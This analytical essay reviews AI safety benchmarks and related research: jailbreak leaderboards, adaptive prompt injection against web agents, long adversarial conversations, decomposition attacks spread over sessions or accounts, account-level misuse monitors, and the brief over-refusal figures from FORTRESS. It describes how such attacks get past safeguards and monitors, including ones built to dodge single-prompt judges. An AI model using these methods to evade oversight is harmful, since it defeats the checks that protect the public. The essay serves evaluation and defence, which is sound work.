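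The overall average hides an even bigger difference between systems. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must average about −0.5 points for all eight to average 7.57. The overall average therefore describes neither group well. Maple and colleagues treat the difference between smaller and larger systems as preliminary because they tested so few.

The average also combines jailbreaks that differ widely in strength. The most effective category produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while four others did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. An attacker who knows which category works best has no reason to use the others.

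### How a gap can be negative

Three of the larger systems (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. A model may misunderstand the rewritten prompt, or the scoring software may misread a disguised reply. A model may also recognise the jailbreak and refuse because of its form, whatever the request inside it. The results don't show which of these happened.

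Suppose an invented model recognises the form of a jailbreak. It gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 plain requests, but when the tester rewrites the same requests as jailbreaks, it refuses 97 and answers 3 unsafely. The gap in safe-response rates is 90 − 97 = −7 points. This model is no harder to misuse than its plain score suggests, because an attacker can ask plainly, which works 10% of the time. For an attacker who can use either method, the higher unsafe rate matters more than the difference between the two.

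A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak may also refuse harmless prompts written in the same style. MLCommons' test has no harmless prompts, so it can't detect this. Maple and colleagues advise reading the scores alongside measures of capability.

### Errors in the scoring

The researchers checked their scoring software against human labels for 859 replies. It marked 16.4% of the unsafe replies as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe.

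Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark. If the software had flagged 37.9% of all safe replies, it would have reported at least 37.9% of replies as unsafe even if every reply had been safe, but it reported only 18.65% under attack. The labelled replies were presumably harder to judge than the rest. Nobody can therefore use these rates to correct the published results.

The software's errors matter most if they are more common under attack, which is plausible because replies to jailbreaks are harder to judge. Suppose 10% of replies are unsafe with or without a jailbreak, and the software catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the safe replies to plain requests and 9% of the safe replies to jailbreaks, it will report unsafe rates of 10.9% and 18.1%, a gap of 7.2 points even though the jailbreaks had no effect. The 7.57 figure is therefore rough, though errors are less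 likely to explain the whole 21-point gap of the smaller systems.

MLCommons also grades each system by comparing its unsafe rate with that of a reference system. A system earns a "Good" if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate. Maple and colleagues argue that this comparison corrects for errors common to all systems, but not for errors that affect some systems more than others. A system with a high unsafe rate can also earn a "Good" if the reference system's rate is high too.

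### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak, rather than measuring an average. They tested closed models through the developers' own interfaces in June and July 2026, so the tests included any filters that ran there.

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. These can combine in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced specialist, for 1,500 in total. They wrote 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

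Trying every combination on every goal would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers used three stages for each field:

1. A combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 goals.
2. The survivors had to succeed on at least half of 24 different goals.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 goals, and counted as universal jailbreaks if they succeeded on at least 75%, or 54.

The first stage is a quick filter that rarely rejects a good attack. If the attempts are independent, a combination that works 75% of the time would fail this stage only about 3% of the time.

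These are the results for the four main models, counting a jailbreak if it was universal in at least one field:

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 chosen | Cost of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations the specialist chose were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The cost estimates come from the random search, so they probably overstate the cost for an attacker with similar experience.

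FAR.AI's scoring software made mistakes too, mostly by missing successes. When checked against human labels for 600 replies, it wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, far too few to make a combination falsely appear to be a universal jailbreak. But it missed 23.6% of the real successes, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes of every combination, even one that worked on all 72 biology goals would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold.

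These errors matter because the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The software doesn't miss every universal jailbreak in biology, since it counted ten for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, a zero in biology is weaker evidence than it looks for Grok and Gemini. The zeros for the other two models have better support, because the human reviewers also read 200 randomly chosen replies from earlier Claude and GPT models and, after rechecking the disputed cases, found no successful jailbreak.

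### Why the $14,000 bound holds only for this search

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average. FAR.AI divided what it spent on the random search by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, which implies total spending of about $3,700. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could only calculate a lower bound on the cost for those models.

The main idea is simple. Suppose a share p of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws is

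(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

If more than about 0.3% of combinations worked, 1,000 random tries would have less than a 5% chance of all failing. So an attacker who draws combinations at random should expect to try at least 330 or so before finding one that works. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives a lower bound on the attack's cost in dollars. FAR.AI's full formula, which also allows for cheap early screening and nearly identical combinations, gives $14,200.

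The bound depends partly on how long FAR.AI searched. If it had tried twice as many combinations and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled with no change to the models.

The share p also refers only to combinations of FAR.AI's 67 techniques. The calculation doesn't estimate the cost to an attacker who uses another method, such as adjusting each attempt to the model's last reply. That cost could be more than $14,000 or much less. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, the next attacker may pay almost nothing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* limits the claim to attackers who search "in this way". The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

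Comparing $58 directly with $14,200 is slightly misleading, because FAR.AI calculated them differently. Timm and colleagues also report estimates using the method behind the $14,200, which assumes an attacker needs just one universal jailbreak and has to confirm that it works. Excluding biology, this gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyberattacks, Grok's cost is $206 by this method but $24 in FAR.AI's announcement.

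On the same basis, the two strongest models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini. FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold spread holds in some fields but not all, though the order of the models doesn't change.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must ensure that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed types reliably gets help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that other developers have described publicly and already use.

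Timm and colleagues say that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee a secure model, but that failing it shows the model lacks state-of-the-art security. This is a good use of a narrow test. Grok 4.5 failed against cheap, mostly public techniques, and results from untested kinds of attack could not make that failure less serious. But a model with no failures might still be easy to break with an attack the test doesn't include. The test's omissions therefore matter much more for models at the top of the table than for those at the bottom.

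### The declared exclusions

MLCommons assumes an attacker who can send one prompt and read the reply. Maple and colleagues list what this leaves out:

- conversations over several turns, including ones in which the attacker adapts
- images
- agents and other systems that use tools
- attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions
- changes to the model's weights, training or training data
- attacks that need access to the model's internal workings
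- attacks on the surrounding infrastructure.

According to the paper, the leaderboard leaves out attacks that need different assumptions about access, different media and different ways of scoring. The paper describes these as limits of the current release, which later versions may extend.

Fairness is another reason why the test has no adaptive attacker. Some of the jailbreaks in MLCommons' collection use a model to improve a prompt over many attempts. MLCommons ran this process on models that it then excluded from the ranking, because having helped to shape the attacks would put them at a disadvantage. Qwen 2.5 7B was left in by mistake, so its gap may be too high. The other ranked systems therefore face prompts tuned on different models, whereas a real attacker would tune the prompts on the target.

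FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because each one requires a long search against the live model, which is practical for a few prompts but not for 1,500 combinations and hundreds of goals. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. FAR.AI found nothing when it tested those models.

FAR.AI also doesn't test agents. It sends chat messages and scores the written replies to find out whether safeguards stop a model from complying with a malicious request. However, it recommends that developers test tool use as well.

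### Coverage of five tests

Other well-known tests have similar limits. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), MLCommons' general safety benchmark, sends one harmful request at a time and scores the reply. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has text requests and 110 requests that come with an image. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, written by specialists.

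| Threat class | MLCommons Jailbreak | FAR.AI | AILuminate | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed jailbreak prompts | Yes | Yes | Plain requests only | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks adapted to the tested model | No | No | No | Yes, some automated methods | No |
| Conversations over several turns | No | Scripted follow-ups only | No | No | No |
| Images | No | Some text sent as images | No | Yes | No |
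| Agents with tools | No | No | No | No | No |
| Changed weights or training | No | No | No | No | No |
| Surrounding infrastructure | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of the "No" entries are explicit exclusions. The others result from how the test works. For example, HarmBench defines an attack as a set of inputs to a model and scores one written reply to each, so its definition doesn't cover attacks that alter the model itself.

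The last three rows are empty for all five tests, so a buyer who consulted all five would have no evidence about those threat classes.

AgentDojo, another benchmark, does test agents. According to Maple and colleagues, it covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. The user is the victim of that attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A model that does well on AgentDojo might still help a malicious user who gives it tools, so the benchmark wouldn't fill the empty row for this kind of misuse.

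Besides the routes of attack in the table, the tests differ in the subjects they cover. FAR.AI doesn't test hate or self-harm. FORTRESS leaves out cyberattacks, partly because Knight and colleagues found it hard to set an objective threshold for automated scoring.

Unlike MLCommons and FAR.AI, FORTRESS pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart, so it also measures how often models refuse harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the 26 models in the original paper, 14.09 out of 100, but it also refused 21.8% of the harmless requests, more than any other model. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 21.69 and refused only 5.2%. FAR.AI found that Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain harmful request before the model could answer, but it didn't test how often the service also blocks legitimate questions about chemistry or computer security.

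Fixed prompts also become outdated. The FORTRESS specialists developed theirs in March and April 2025 by probing the models of the time. The lowest risk score on Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds about 510 private prompts, is now 8.24, compared with 12.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may have better safeguards, or they may just be better at resisting the kinds of prompts that worked in 2025.

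### Which gaps new prompts could fill

Under the criterion for structural exclusion, new items can fill a gap only if the existing harness can deliver and score them. Most missing subjects meet this condition, since a request about self-harm reaches a model the same way as a request about explosives. Many missing jailbreak techniques meet it too. MLCommons sorts single-prompt jailbreaks into 17 mechanisms in eight categories. It implemented at least one from each category and can add the rest as new prompts.

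The harness could deliver the jailbreak that MLCommons dropped, but the scoring software couldn't evaluate the results. Adding more prompts of that kind would not have helped until somebody changed the software.

A jailbreak test may leave out an image attack because nobody has added it or because the test can't accept images. HarmBench accepts images, so a tester can add new ones. MLCommons' current harness handles only text and would need a new interface first.

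Leaderboards can partly test attacks that take several turns of conversation. FAR.AI's software can already send a scripted follow-up, so testing other scripts would only require adding new items. If the attacker has to respond to what the model says, the tester needs a person or a program to play the attacker. Otherwise, the tester can replay conversations that worked before. Gray Swan includes multi-turn attacks in its tests of chemical and biological misuse, which cover 54 models, so a leaderboard can include them on a large scale.

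Testing longer conversations still wouldn't cover a decomposition attack spread over separate chats or accounts, because the harness would keep no history between chats. Ghosh and colleagues say AILuminate doesn't address the cumulative effects of repeated interactions.

Adaptive attacks become static once a tester saves the prompts that worked, much as the FORTRESS specialists did after probing several models. The harness has to run a new search against every model to keep the attacks adaptive, as HarmBench does for some of its methods. Models then face the same method but different prompts, and testing each one takes more computation.

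Testing the last three rows of the table takes more than prompts. To include agents, a tester has to give them tools and something to act on, then score what they do as well as what they write. Maple and colleagues point to WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, which records separately whether an attack diverted the agent and whether the attack achieved the attacker's final goal. To include attacks on infrastructure, such as taking over an account with fewer restrictions, a tester needs a whole service to attack.

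Changing a model's weights requires access to its files. Outsiders don't normally have these files for closed models such as the ones FAR.AI tested, so leaving attacks on the weights out of its leaderboard probably matters less. But anyone can download the eight systems that MLCommons tested and retrain them. A small Resilience Gap is evidence about how those systems respond to prompts, and not about how easily retraining could remove their refusals altogether.

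## How do language model defences score when left-out attacks are tried?

Researchers have tried several of the attacks that leaderboards leave out: adaptive attacks, long conversations and misuse spread over separate requests. These attacks usually succeeded more often than the ones in standard tests, sometimes by enough to change which model or defence looked best. But part of the increase came from new test items, which an ordinary leaderboard could have added, and a few models resisted the attacks well. Most of the studies used small or older models, so nobody can use their figures to correct the scores of today's top-ranked models.

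### Adaptive attacks on web agents

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Two of them let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones.

A comparison like this mixes two changes, because the attacks were both adaptive and new to the defences. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They tested defences for web agents, which are AI systems that use websites on someone's behalf. The attacker controls part of a web page and tries to divert the agent from its user's task.

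The researchers built 180 attack pages for each of two kinds of agent. One kind receives only a screenshot, and the other also receives a list of the page's buttons and text fields. The researchers tested each defence three times on every page, for 540 runs. An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the attacker's goal before the defence intervened.

The defences first faced the pages in a fixed form. An attacker who knew how each defence worked then had up to 10 attempts per page to find a version that succeeded. The researchers also ran the defences on an older benchmark, VPI-Bench. These are the attack success rates for the second kind of agent, alone and with four of the defences:

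| Defence | VPI-Bench | New pages, fixed | New pages, adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | – |
| WARD-0.8B | 0% | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| WARD-2B | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |

All four defences got a perfect score on VPI-Bench. The two versions of WARD failed almost as badly on the new fixed pages as they did after the attacker adapted. Those pages reach the agent in the same way as the old ones, so leaving them out of the older benchmark was a sampling gap. Of the four, only SnapGuard did much worse once the attacker adapted. Averaged over all 11 defences for this kind of agent, attacks succeeded 81% of the time with fixed pages and 92% with adapted ones.

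Adaptation also changed the ranking. SnapGuard was far ahead of the other detectors on the fixed pages, but DeAction did slightly better after adaptation. These figures don't include false alarms, which DeAction raised in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, while the other detectors raised none.

The undefended agent's 35.1% on VPI-Bench is low because some of the attacks need several steps, which the agent rarely finished. The four defences' zeros are still meaningful because the undefended agent tried to follow the attacker's instructions in 98.8% of runs, and the defences stopped every attempt.

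Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell from 87.0% to zero, but the detector flagged 76.7% of harmless pages with a similar layout, up from 1.1%. A leaderboard that scored only the attacks would have ranked the retrained detector first.

The agent in these tests was a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Pages that had worked against it also worked against two other open-weight models 84% to 95% of the time, on average, so the weakness isn't limited to one model. The results don't show how the leading commercial agents would do.

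### Long conversations

A user who gets a refusal can keep asking. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how well three open-weight models withstand this persistence. They used two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, and a classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

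For short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message and followed all the branches until the model had replied six times. That becomes impossible for long conversations because the number of branches doubles with each message. They therefore sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request, each with 51 replies from the model. These are the shares of safe replies:

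| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On the weapons request, a test that stopped after one reply would have given all three models a perfect score.

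Persistence helps an attacker even against a model that never weakens. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 51 would be

1 − 0.9⁵¹ ≈ 99.5%.

The table also shows that someone who had already been asking for a while was more likely to succeed on the next attempt than someone who had just started.

The cause of the decline is unclear. The simulated user's messages generally became less openly harmful as the conversations went on, so an increase in openly harmful requests doesn't explain it. Earlier unsafe replies remain in the conversation and may make further ones more likely, but the experiment didn't isolate that effect.

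Two requests are too few to estimate how common the problem is. The percentages also depend on a single automated judge, and the text before a late reply may have influenced how the judge labelled it. I trust the direction of the result more than the exact figures.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a broader collection of 10,389 adversarial conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful aims. Some categories of harm that looked safe in single-prompt tests had much higher attack success rates over several turns. However, the researchers built the collection from conversations that had already worked on other models, so it is good for finding weaknesses but a poor guide to how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

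### Misuse spread over separate requests

Decomposition attacks are harder to score, because the tester has to check whether the attacker can complete the whole task and whether they needed the guarded model to do it. For an easy task, a free model that refuses nothing may be good enough.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, created Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to deal with both problems. They define misuse uplift as

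uplift = success rate with the strong, guarded model − success rate with a weak, unguarded model.

An attacker gets positive uplift only if the guarded model contributes something that the weak one could not.

To measure this, they needed questions that weak models get wrong and safety-trained models refuse. They also needed to know the right answers, so they kept only questions on which several strong models with few safeguards agreed. About 1% of the candidates met all these conditions, which left 50 multiple-choice questions in biology. These are the shares that an attacker answered correctly with each guarded model, using the better of two versions of decomposition:

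| Guarded model | Direct request | Best jailbreak tried | Decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

A jailbreak test would have put GPT-5 ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 28 points, but the two scored about the same under decomposition attacks. Similarly, GPT-5.5 led in EvoHarmBench's one-shot test, but its lead disappeared after the prompts were rewritten.

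Decomposition made the most difference for GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. It did no better than the best jailbreak against o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that pattern holds for other models, a jailbreak leaderboard is most misleading about the highest-ranked models.

The figures in the table are success rates, so the baseline still has to come off. The published example questions have four options, which means that guessing would get about 25% right. Brown and colleagues describe their weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, as close to guessing. GPT-5's uplift under decomposition was therefore about

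50.6 − 25 ≈ 26 percentage points.

The same calculation gives about −6 points for the best jailbreak. Refusals count as wrong answers, so an attacker who used that jailbreak on GPT-5 would have scored lower than one who guessed.

Uplift also depends on what else the attacker has. When the researchers replaced the weak model with Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open-weight model, it answered 73% of the questions both with and without GPT-5's help. The uplift was zero because the attacker no longer needed GPT-5, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5's safeguards worked. As open-weight models improve, the uplift on any fixed set of questions will shrink, and testers will have to find harder questions.

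With only 50 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of questions alone, so gaps of a few points in the table mean little. The results are also limited because choosing the right option is easier than carrying out a dangerous task, and because developers have since replaced these models with newer ones.

The studies also gave attackers different limits, so their success rates can't show which kind of attack is the most dangerous. Brown and colleagues allowed every method at most 12 calls to the guarded model per question and had to modify the jailbreaks to fit. The attacker in the web agent study had 10 attempts per page, and the simulated user in the long conversations got 51 replies.

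### Results on newer models

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They divided each of two harmful tasks, one physical and one involving computers, into parts and delivered the same parts in three ways. They ran each combination of model, task and delivery 20 times. An attempt counted as a success if it met at least half of the criteria for the task.

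| Delivery | Average attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| All parts in one prompt | 18.7% |
| One conversation, one part at a time | 26% |
| A separate session for each part | 37.4% |

The parts stayed the same, so this design isolates the effect of how the requests arrive. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failed attempts as the requests spread out, which suggests that the models' safeguards had less to react to.

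The average doesn't apply to every model. Spreading the requests out made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol met none of the criteria for the physical task, however the parts arrived. FAR.AI had also found no universal jailbreak for that model, so its good leaderboard result agrees with this test, which is outside the leaderboard's scope. Isak and Dressman warn that two tasks and 20 runs per combination are too few to rank individual models.

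### Detectors that follow an account

A company that runs a model can defend it by looking at all the requests from one account together. MLCommons' jailbreak test starts a new conversation for every prompt, so its scores could not reflect this kind of defence.

Brown and colleagues first tried to detect misuse one prompt at a time. They trained a classifier on examples of the attacks it would face, and it reached an AUC of 0.89 for jailbreaks but only 0.76 for decomposition. They then stored up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each account and had a model judge them together. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained classifier.

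When the researchers set the account-level detector to catch 90% of attacks, 81% to 87% of its flags were still false alarms, depending on how many harmless requests the attacker mixed in. A company that blocked every flagged account would therefore mostly block honest customers. (The paper calls these figures false positive rates, but they are the share of flags that were wrong, or one minus the precision.)

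Isak and Dressman got better results on 336 test cases. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. Their own detector, which records what each user has obtained across sessions, caught 75.0%, and about 95% of its flags were correct. A simpler detector that reviewed the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions caught 72.0%, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions. Their detector relies on experts to list the components of each attack in advance, and would miss any attack they had not listed.

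How much a monitor gains from seeing the conversation history depends on how a benchmark chooses its requests. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), all nine models tested both ways did better on decomposition when they saw all the messages so far than when they saw only the latest one. But the AUC rose by only 0.033 to 0.089, because the single-message monitors were already good. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 0.904 to 0.968. Some monitors also flagged 15% to 57% of a set of matched cases before they contained any labelled evidence of misuse, although the benchmark allowed for only 10%.

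Mehta and Selvanayagam (2026), in *FragBench*, found a much larger gap. They based their benchmark on 24 real cyberattack campaigns and revised the requests to get past a judge that saw one prompt at a time, so that judge performed close to chance by design. Detectors that saw each user's activity across sessions scored between 0.88 and 0.96 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed attacks and false alarms. This shows that the history contains a usable signal, but the size of the gap reflects how the researchers selected the requests more than it reflects ordinary traffic.

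Tests that include conversation history can also introduce new faults. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) examined CoSafe, an existing collection whose labels separate gradual attacks from direct ones. Every gradual attack had three user messages and every direct attack had one, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect score. They built their own benchmark from conversations that all had eight user messages.

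All these account-level results assume that the company can tell which requests come from the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, and none of the ten defences they tested could stop the attacks while keeping wrongful blocks within the limits they had set. Brown and colleagues point out that using many accounts takes time and money and may look suspicious. A benchmark that labels every request with its true user can't measure how much protection these obstacles provide.

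## Do attackers move to routes that are not tested?

Attackers do use routes that safeguard tests leave out. There is weaker evidence that they moved there because the tested routes had become harder, and almost none that the tests caused the hardening. People often run these claims together, as when someone says that liveness tests pushed fraudsters into injection, but each needs different evidence:

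| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Attackers use untested routes | Attacks on live systems, sorted by route |
| They moved there because the tested routes became harder | Figures for both routes before and after the hardening, and for similar systems that didn't change |
| Testing caused the hardening | Developers improved what the test covers more than what it leaves out, and did so after the test began |

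Even counting attacks by route is hard, because a company can count only the attacks it notices. A bank that installs injection detection will start recording attacks it used to miss, so its count of injection attacks will rise even if attackers are doing nothing new.

### What movement does to the success rate

Suppose 1,000 people each try once to get past a bank's face check. The leaderboard tests photos and masks held up to the camera, and these succeed 1% of the time. Injection, which the leaderboard doesn't test, succeeds 30% of the time. If a share q of the attempts use injection, the overall success rate is

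0.01 × (1 − q) + 0.30 × q.

If 10% of the attempts use injection, 3.9% of all attempts succeed. If 90% do, 27.1% succeed. The product's leaderboard score is the same in both cases.

At 3.9%, the real success rate is already almost four times the published one. So a buyer has reason to worry about untested routes even if no attacker ever moves. Movement matters for a different question, which is whether the hardening made the bank safer. Say the product used to accept 20% of photos and masks, and 900 of the 1,000 attackers used them:

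| | Attempts at the camera | Attempts by injection | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the hardening | 900 | 100 | 180 + 30 = 210 |
| After, nobody moves | 900 | 100 | 9 + 30 = 39 |
| After, 400 move | 500 | 500 | 5 + 150 = 155 |
| After, 800 move | 100 | 900 | 1 + 270 = 271 |

In the last row, the bank has a better liveness check but more fraud than before. Fraud increases only if about 590 or more of the 900 switch, roughly two-thirds. If fewer switch, the better check still reduces fraud, but by much less than you would expect from the leaderboard score.

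### Growth figures for injection attacks

Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence's *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer’s Guide* (2026) forecasts 122 million injection attempts in 2026 and more than 301 million in 2028, or about 57% growth a year. These figures are analysts' forecasts of attempts, not counts of successful frauds. The report also forecasts that companies will run more than 4 billion injection checks a year by 2028, or about 13 for every attempt. That rate of attack seems high for a service whose users are mostly ordinary customers.

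iProov (2023), which sells face checks, reported 295% more "novel face swaps" in the second half of 2022 than in the first. These are deepfakes that put one person's face over another's in a video. The company first saw them in 2022, so the increase may have started from a small number of cases.

Others in the industry describe the same trend but give no figures. ABI Research, another analyst firm, says injection attacks are rising and cause vendors more difficulty than any other type. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium, a laboratory that tests these products, told Biometric Update that the attacks have increased very rapidly.

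All of these organisations sell reports, tests or products related to injection, so their growth rates are somewhat suspect. It is much safer to believe that attackers use this route. The French cybersecurity agency, which had no products to sell, required testers to try injection from 2021.

### Better liveness checks or cheaper tools?

Alan Goode, chief analyst at Goode Intelligence, thinks fraudsters turned to injection partly because presentation attack detection had become effective. Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel* reports that other speakers on his panel also discussed this. Allgrove calls presentation attack detection "fairly mature". In 2023, iProov's chief executive, Andrew Bud, told Biometric Update that injected deepfakes could be used against systems that resist presentation attacks fairly well.

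These people see a lot of attacks and their explanation makes sense, but injection could also have grown for reasons unrelated to liveness checks. Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence give three in their own guide: more companies sign up customers remotely, more of them check existing customers through an app, and generative AI has made convincing fakes cheap to make. ABI Research adds that an injection attack doesn't need a person in front of a camera, so one attacker can run many. French researchers quoted by Biometric Update in 2022 pointed to the attacker's control of the phone. Allgrove also blames online communities that share instructions, one of them with 45,000 users.

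Either explanation could account for the same switch. Suppose a fraudster makes $100 from each success. At first, a photo attack costs $5 and works 20% of the time, for an average profit of 0.20 × 100 − 5 = $15 per attempt. An injection attack costs $25 and works 30% of the time, for an average profit of $5.

| | Profit from a photo | Profit from injection | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
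| At first | $15 | $5 | Photo |
| Photos now work only 1% of the time | −$4 | $5 | Injection |
| Injection now costs only $5 | $15 | $25 | Injection |

Counting only injection attacks would show the same rise in the last two rows. Telling them apart would also require figures for presentation attacks, preferably from several banks. If better checks drove attackers away, presentation attacks should fall at the banks that improved their checks, and injection should grow more there than at banks that didn't. If cheap tools are the cause, injection should grow at both groups of banks. Neither the forecast nor iProov's percentage allows this comparison.

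The hardening was also uneven. Biometric specialists largely regard the detection of simple fakes as a solved problem, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*. NIST's 2023 results support that view for ordinary photos but not for some of the undisclosed types of presentation attack. Goode's explanation therefore works better for attackers who used to hold up a photo than for those capable of the harder types, who could have kept presenting fakes to the camera.

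Goode claims only that better detection was part of the reason, which is probably right. Nobody has shown how large a part.

### Attackers who choose weaker language models

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the agency had seen attackers combining automated security-testing tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to models that run on a company's own servers.

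The NCSC said the main changes were speed, persistence and low cost. It found no new kinds of weakness behind the attacks, and it thinks the tools give a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The NCSC's statement covers what attackers use, but it doesn't show that safeguards on the leading models drove them to it. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, comes closer to that claim. He said that even easily available models such as the Chinese-made DeepSeek can be powerful in the right hands, and that the safeguards on these older models are "easy to overcome". At worst, an attacker could start a new session and try again. This is good evidence that weak safeguards are convenient for attackers, though they may have chosen those models for other reasons.

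Attackers may also choose open-weight models for reasons other than weak safeguards, such as capability and privacy. Lawfare describes these models as now extremely useful for various offensive tasks. It cites an independent evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 performed competitively on structured cybersecurity tasks against leading American models released a month or two earlier, though it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, July 2026) reports that better open-weight models give attackers more options outside monitored services, and that underground markets sell jailbroken models. An attacker who wanted only a low price, or only to avoid being watched, would make the same choice as one who wanted a model that doesn't refuse.

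FAR.AI's cost estimates show that an attacker could save money by choosing a model that is easier to jailbreak, but they are not evidence that any attacker has switched models.

Many attackers still use well-defended models, or at least keep trying to. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may go elsewhere to avoid its monitoring. We therefore can't tell from the bans how many attackers left. Measuring that would require following the same people from one model to another, or comparing misuse of several models before and after one of them got stronger safeguards.

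Another problem with using this as evidence about untested routes is that an attacker who switches from a strong model to a weak one has moved to another target, and leaderboards do test weak models. MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark tests only open-weight models. The strong model's score may be accurate, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the model's safeguards prevent, because the attacker can get similar help elsewhere.

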